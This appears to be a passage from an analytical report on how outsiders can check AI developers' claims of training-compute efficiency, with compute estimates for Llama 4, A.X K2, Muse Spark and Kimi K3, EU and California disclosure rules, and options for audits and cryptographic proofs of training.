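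A forecaster therefore has to decide whether Meta's gain moved the frontier. Suppose Meta's recipe in April 2025 was a third as efficient as the best one, in line with the earlier rough comparison of Maverick and Kimi K2. A tenfold gain over the next year would make Meta's recipe 3.3 times as efficient as that best recipe had been. If the best recipe improved threefold in the same year, Meta would have roughly caught up, and the frontier would have moved at its usual pace.

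The choice strongly affects forecasts of effective compute at the frontier. The next table starts in April 2025 and assumes that each year physical compute grows fourfold and recipes normally improve threefold. The fourfold growth matches the doubling every six months that Ho and colleagues cite.

| How the forecaster counts Meta's gain | Growth in effective compute, first year | Growth after two years | Time to 1,000-fold growth |
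|---|---|---|---|
| Meta caught up, and the frontier improved threefold | 12-fold | 144-fold | 2.8 years |
| The frontier improved tenfold once, then threefold a year | 40-fold | 480-fold | 2.3 years |
| The frontier now improves tenfold every year | 40-fold | 1,600-fold | 1.9 years |

A capability that needs 1,000 times more effective compute would arrive about 11 months earlier under the last assumption than under the first. Treating the gain as a single jump moves the date by about six months.

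Most of the available evidence favors catch-up. Magic's figure of 3.3 for Muse Spark over Kimi K2, which came out nine months earlier, corresponds to a 4.9-fold gain per year. That is faster than the usual estimate but within its confidence interval. But Kimi K2 may not have had the best recipe of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base models of their leading systems, so outsiders cannot tell how far Meta was behind them in 2025 or whether it has passed them since.

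Meta's full tenfold efficiency gain matters for forecasting how many companies can build a given model, even if Meta only caught up with other developers, provided that the gain holds at that model's scale.

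## Records of compute and data: outside estimates, disclosure rules and audits

An efficiency claim is a ratio of two amounts of compute, neither of which can be measured from benchmark scores. When developers reveal too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI searches leaderboards for models that score as well as those known to have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to find very large training runs, but it cannot test an efficiency claim because it assumes that the model is about as efficient as its competitors. A test requires records of the training run, such as how many tokens the model processed or how long the chips ran.

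### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders can estimate a run's compute from the model or from the hardware. The 6ND rule uses the model's active parameters and training tokens. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can theoretically perform. Developers often do not clearly report the inputs needed for an estimate, so *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its model database, describes how its staff fill the gaps and record their confidence in each estimate.

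The 6ND rule leaves out some computation, such as attention over long texts, but this is usually small. The inputs are a larger source of error, since a developer may report the size of its dataset instead of the number of tokens the model processed.

The hardware method has larger errors, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, and that range alone can change an estimate of compute by a factor of 2.3. Peak speed is also ambiguous. Recent Nvidia chips are twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and data sheets often quote speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, which are double again but rarely apply to pretraining.

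The 6ND count also leaves out some of the chips' work. To save memory, a developer can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, without teaching the model anything more.

### Checking one estimate against the other

Few developers publish enough information for both methods. The South Korean company SK Telecom did so in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Its model has 33 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, which gives 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. Pretraining used 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days.

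Meta published similar figures for Llama 4. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes 22 trillion tokens and 2.38 million H100 hours for Maverick, and 40 trillion tokens and 5 million H100 hours for Scout. Both models have 17 billion active parameters. Dividing each run's 6ND compute estimate by what its chips could have done at full speed in those hours gives its utilization.

| Model | Tokens | 6ND compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
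|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.38 million (H100) | 26% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million (H100) | 23% | 11% |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.86 million (B200) | 23% | 12% |

The results are plausible and close together, which is good evidence that the published figures are right. Two kinds of record therefore support Maverick's 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the baseline for Meta's tenfold claim. An estimate from chip-hours alone, assuming 25% of peak 16-bit speed, would have come within 10% of the 6ND figure for all three models.

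The same person could easily have overestimated the compute used for A.X K2. SK Telecom trained it with 8-bit numbers, so the hardware's 8-bit peak is the natural one to use. Assuming 25% of that peak gives 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the 6ND figure. Part of the gap comes from recomputation, which SK Telecom applied to every layer. Counting that work raises A.X K2's utilization from 12% to about 16% of the 8-bit peak.

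The 6ND figure is a little low. If A.X K2's attention heads are the same size as those in DeepSeek-V3, whose attention design it adopts, attention adds as much as 8% to the compute per token at a text length of 4,096 tokens and multiplies it by about 3.5 at 128,000. But SK Telecom used the shorter length for 96% of the tokens, so total compute rises by only about a tenth.

Chip-hours also give an upper limit on compute without any assumption about utilization. Even at full 8-bit speed, SK Telecom's chips could not have performed more than 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 70 days. Such a limit helps in checking efficiency claims, because a developer that wants to look efficient has a reason to understate the compute used for its new model.

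SK Telecom's efficiency claim for A.X K2 is hard to judge even with the compute disclosed. The model has as many active parameters as its predecessor, A.X K1, but trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens instead of about 10 trillion, so it took roughly 15% less compute. It scored higher on every benchmark, by more than 30 percentage points on some. SK Telecom credits better data. But it also mixed instruction-style examples into the later stages of pretraining, which can raise benchmark scores much as training on the test task does, and it used stronger open models to write some of the data. Comparing the two base models' losses on neutral text would be more informative than comparing their benchmark scores.

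### Muse Spark and Kimi K3

The October release of Muse Spark Open supplied the parameter count needed for the 6ND estimate of training compute, but not the token count. Meta gives 816 billion total parameters, 42 billion of them active, so each trillion training tokens takes 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The model would have passed Maverick's training compute after about 9 trillion tokens. Kimi K3, with 104.2 billion active parameters, would have passed it after 3.6 trillion.

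| Training tokens | Muse Spark Open (FLOP) | Relative to Maverick | Kimi K3 (FLOP) | Relative to Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 |
| 20 trillion | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5.6 |
| 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10^24 | 3.4 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 8.4 |
| 40 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4.5 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 11 |

Meta's announcement of the release gives no token count, but European law required the company to publish a rough one. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), last updated in July, puts the training data for Muse Spark at more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It gives the same range for audio, and for images and video combined. A model with 42 billion active parameters that processed 10 trillion text tokens once would have used slightly more compute than Maverick on text alone. With 10 trillion tokens in each of the three categories,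 it would have used 3.4 times as much as Maverick.

This is the best public evidence that Meta did not train Muse Spark itself with a tenth of Maverick's compute. To process 10 trillion text tokens within that budget, the model could have had no more than 3.7 billion active parameters.

Meta's summary is still too vague to calculate compute from. "More than 10 trillion" has no upper limit, and it describes the size of the dataset, which can differ from the number of tokens processed in training. SK Telecom, for example, trained on roughly half of its pool of about 16.2 trillion tokens, while Reflection AI trained Beam on many tokens more than once. Audio counts are especially uncertain because the same recording can yield 80 times more tokens under one convention than another, as in Xiaomi's models. The summary also covers data collected up to June 2026, two months after the launch, and does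 not separate pretraining from later stages.

It is also uncertain whether the April model had 42 billion active parameters. PyTorch says that Muse Spark Open shares a base model with version 1.3, but doesn't mention the April version. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's description of version 1.2 as a "coding-focused update" to version 1.1, for which Meta greatly increased training compute on coding tasks. Such an update doesn't need a new base model, so all the versions may share one.

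For Kimi K3, outsiders lack an input to each method because Moonshot has published neither the token total nor the chip-hours. The hardware method is of little use when all its inputs are guesses. If Moonshot used 2,000 to 8,000 chips like the H100, in line with Tencent Tech's guess in its guide to *Kimi K3*, and ran them for 60 to 120 days at 15% to 35% of peak 16-bit speed, the estimate ranges from 1.5 × 10^24 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a 19-fold range, equivalent to 2.5 trillion to 46 trillion tokens.

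### Compute outside the final run

An exact count of the compute used in the final training run can still omit much of the compute that contributed to a model's performance. The omission can be largest when the model was trained by distillation. Epoch AI separates the compute for distillation into three amounts: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the probabilities that the student learns to imitate. Official counts usually include only the student's training.

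Maverick's teacher was Llama 4 Behemoth. Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, gives Behemoth 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens, which comes to at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 23 times Maverick's training compute. Producing the teacher's probabilities for one token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, or 5.8 × 10^11 FLOP, which is 5.6 times the compute needed to train Maverick on the same token.

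It is hard to decide how much of this compute to attribute to Maverick. Meta trained Maverick and Behemoth together, an arrangement called codistillation, so it could reuse some of the probabilities that Behemoth produced during its own training. Behemoth was still in training when Meta released Maverick, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent review of Meta's documents. Meta later abandoned Behemoth, which it had also used to teach Scout. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the details of the distillation as undisclosed.

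If Meta compared against the finished Maverick and counted only Maverick's own training run, adding all of Behemoth's compute would raise a tenfold gain to about 240-fold. Few people would find that figure useful, because it would credit the new recipe with avoiding a failed project. But a team reproducing Maverick from nothing would have to train some kind of teacher, so leaving Behemoth out entirely would also distort the comparison.

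Synthetic data, or training data generated by other models, can bias the comparison the other way. Meta's summary for Muse Spark states that "a collection of generative AI models" produced some of the training data, including image captions and ideal responses, but it doesn't name the models or say how much data they produced. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes at least 2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly a tenth of Maverick's compute, or almost as much as Meta's claim allows for the whole new recipe. If much of the data came from other models and Meta did not count their compute, the true saving could be well below tenfold.

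The share of compute used to generate synthetic data varies widely between developers. Epoch AI reports that it was about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and calls this an extreme case. The EU counts this compute toward its legal threshold, while President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI did not. Epoch leaves it out of its own estimates, so readers cannot use its public database to correct an efficiency multiplier for it.

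Disclosures about post-training have similar omissions. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models, each for a combination of subject and reasoning effort, and distilled them into the final model, according to third-party notes on its technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*. The compute used for this doesn't affect a pretraining multiplier, but it belongs in any total for the finished model.

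Experiments usually cost more than the final training run they lead to. Denain and Wu compared companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The figures for OpenAI are earlier estimates.

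| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume a utilization rate and a price per chip-hour, and because one video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total. They are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, so their share of FLOP is probably smaller.

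Even so, the final run's share of compute spending limits what a tenfold multiplier can save. If the run accounts for 10% of a company's compute spending, making it 90% cheaper lowers the total by only 9%. At MiniMax's share, the total falls by 20%. The company saves much more only if its experiments also become cheaper, or if it spreads the cost of finding the recipe over several models.

### What the law requires developers to reveal

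European regulators can require developers to disclose training figures that outsiders lack. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, the training time, and the amount and origin of the data. Providers must give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

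The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and providers must notify the Commission when a model reaches that level. Kimi K3 would cross the threshold after 16 trillion pretraining tokens, slightly more than the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot reported for Kimi K2. Muse Spark Open would need about 40 trillion. The legal duties that apply to these models could therefore depend on token totals that the two companies have not published.

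The AI Office has no duty to check the claims in a launch post, and the documentation rules don't require developers to report a compute multiplier. But an official with the compute figures for Muse Spark could see at once whether the released model used more compute than Maverick. Confidentiality rules may prevent the AI Office from sharing the figures.

The public gets only a summary of the training data. The EU's disclosure rules took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. When the template appeared, the lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) described it in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* as transparency in aggregate rather than in detail. Providers give a size range for each kind of data, not an exact count, and the template does not cover compute. Providers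 must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to Pinsent Masons.

Providers were slow to comply. Earlier in 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. By December, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries for its *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker but could not find one for another 46 models that appeared to need it. The tracker also cites a news report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

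The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Meta's summary for Muse Spark got a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ on both. The marks are low because of answers like Meta's to the question about websites, which refers readers to a page about the company's web crawlers instead of listing domains. Small open projects such as Pleias and Apertus earned the best grades.

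Even a perfect training-data summary would not be enough to verify an efficiency claim. The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise their rights over copyrighted and personal data, and the grades measure how well they do that. Muse Spark's token range is useful for estimating compute only because Meta also published the number of active parameters.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires even less disclosure about efficiency. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone almost certainly leaves Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 below that threshold, since they would need about 400 trillion and 160 trillion pretraining tokens, respectively, to reach it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish safety frameworks and, at release, a report on matters such as intended uses and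 risk assessments. They do not have to publish training compute, token counts or the evidence behind an efficiency claim.

### What companies reveal voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Meta, whose score was based on Llama 4, met 5 of the 20 indicators on training data and none of those on the compute of the final run, total compute including experiments, training duration and the amount of hardware.

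Stanford CRFM scored compute as zero because Meta reported chip-hours instead of FLOP, and a company that published nothing would have got the same score. Yet the chip-hours and token count are enough to estimate Maverick's compute in two ways. Meta's disclosure about Llama 4 was good for checking efficiency claims, and much better than its disclosure about Muse Spark.

To earn the index's compute point, a company needs to report FLOP to only one significant figure and explain how it counted them. That is precise enough to check a claimed tenfold saving, since a reported 2 × 10^24 could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^24 without changing the conclusion. The index has a separate item for total compute including experiments. If a developer published both numbers, readers could see how much of its compute the headline ratio covers.

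Financial records are another source. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai were possible only because stock-market rules required the companies to report their spending, and Denain and Wu expected similar records when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic go public. Such records are harder to distort than a launch post, because auditors check them and investors can sue over false ones. But they give annual totals in dollars, which outsiders cannot divide among individual models without further disclosure.

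### Audits that keep the recipe private

An auditor could test a multiplier without publishing the recipe behind it. The developer would first freeze both recipes being compared, so that it could not fit them to the test. The auditor would then choose the held-out text and the model sizes, including at least one larger than any the developer had used. The runs would take place on the developer's machines. The auditor would fit the curves with independent code and publish the measure of performance, the range of compute tested and a range for the multiplier.

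The computing cost is small. The table's figures are for H100 chips that run at 25% of their 16-bit peak and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the prices Denain and Wu use.

| Check | Compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Muse Spark's base model on 10 million private tokens | 8 × 10^17 | 1 | Under $5 |
| Small-model ladders for two recipes | 10^22 | 11,000 | $17,000–34,000 |
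| Repeat of a random 1% of a run the size of Maverick's | 2.2 × 10^22 | 25,000 | $38,000–76,000 |
| New recipe trained with a tenth of Maverick's compute | 2.2 × 10^23 | 250,000 | $380,000–760,000 |

The last check requires no extrapolation from the fitted curves and would cost under a million dollars at these prices. Staff time and delays to other work would add to that, but the total would be modest for a company that builds gigawatt data centers. If the resulting model matched Maverick on tests chosen by an auditor, Meta's claim would be true on those tests.

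A ladder of small models would be harder to build for the old recipe, because Maverick was trained partly by learning from Behemoth. The auditor would have to decide whether to give each small model the same teacher and how to count the teacher's compute. Using the finished Maverick as a single point avoids these choices, but over-training would still affect the comparison.

Measuring a base model's loss is the cheapest check and needs the least access. An evaluator could send private text to the developer's server, which would return a single probability for each token. The weights would never leave the company, and competitors could learn little from ten million of these probabilities. The evaluator could use the text only once, because the developer would then have seen it. The evaluator would also need proof that the server was running the model described in the training records. A cryptographic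 hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if they change, would provide this proof.

Like any measurement of loss, the result would still need a compute figure to go with it.

### Logs and cryptographic proofs of training

Training logs can supply the missing compute figure. In "proof of learning", which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An auditor picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for each and compares the results with the saved parameters. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, checking 44 of them would have a 99% chance of exposing the fraud.

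An honest rerun never matches the log exactly, because chips add numbers in varying orders and rounding makes the results differ slightly. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and later researchers showed that someone can exploit this tolerance to forge a log. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the differences in 2024 by controlling how each chip rounds. They reproduced training exactly across different types of GPU, but their largest model was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Muse Spark Open has about 360 times as many active parameters, spread over many chips that exchange data constantly.

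Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less, because they let a developer prove that it trained a model by the stated procedure on data it has committed to, without showing anyone the data or the parameters. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues demonstrated such a proof in 2024 for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Anyone could check the proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. At that rate, proving a training run of a million images would take nearly two years. The method would have to become many orders of magnitude faster before a developer could use it for a large language model.

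Logs prove that a developer performed certain calculations, but an efficiency claim also requires that the developer performed no others. A complete log from randomly chosen starting parameters to the finished model rules out secret pretraining before the recorded run, but not a hidden teacher or a large model that wrote the training data. To detect these, the auditor would also have to trace the origin of the data and compare the logged compute with records of how the company's chips were used at the time.

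Ordinary records may be enough to check a claim as large as tenfold. Scheduling software already tracks which jobs ran on which chips, and a cloud provider's invoices or a data center's power readings are difficult to fake after the fact. An auditor could use these records to calculate a ceiling on compute like the one for A.X K2. The ceiling would be several times higher than the compute actually used, so even an honest developer's figure would fall well below it. But a developer that understated its compute tenfold might have trouble explaining what else its chips had been doing.

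### Trade secrets and security

Developers' strongest argument for secrecy is that a competitor who learns a training recipe avoids most of the cost of finding it. If experiments take up around 90% of compute spending, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, a company that learned which ones had worked could avoid much of that spending. An auditor who saw the architecture, data mixture and training settings would be one more person who might leak them or join a rival.

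That argument applies more strongly to some disclosures than to others. A compute total gives away very little, as Magic's list of training runs shows, so publishing it is easier to justify than publishing details of the training data. A token count reveals a little more, because together with the number of active parameters it shows how heavily the developer over-trained the model. Data sources are the most sensitive item that the law now requires developers to disclose, since a rival could copy a good list of websites. During the debate over the EU template, Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets should not be a blanket excuse for withholding information about training data where there are legitimate reasons to publish it.

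The security objection is more serious for audits than for published numbers, because each additional person with access to a recipe makes theft more likely. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, or by choosing the tests and watching the results while the developer's staff run the code. They then have to trust that the code they see is the recipe the company really uses. A developer could also exaggerate its gains by deliberately making the baseline worse, and an auditor with limited access would find it hard to tell this from poor tuning.

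If developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who reports a disappointing multiplier may not be hired again. Regulators could appoint the auditors instead, but they have little reason to use scarce experts to check a marketing claim. They would have a better reason if the multiplier determined whether a company had to run safety tests, as it did under the early version of Anthropic's policy.
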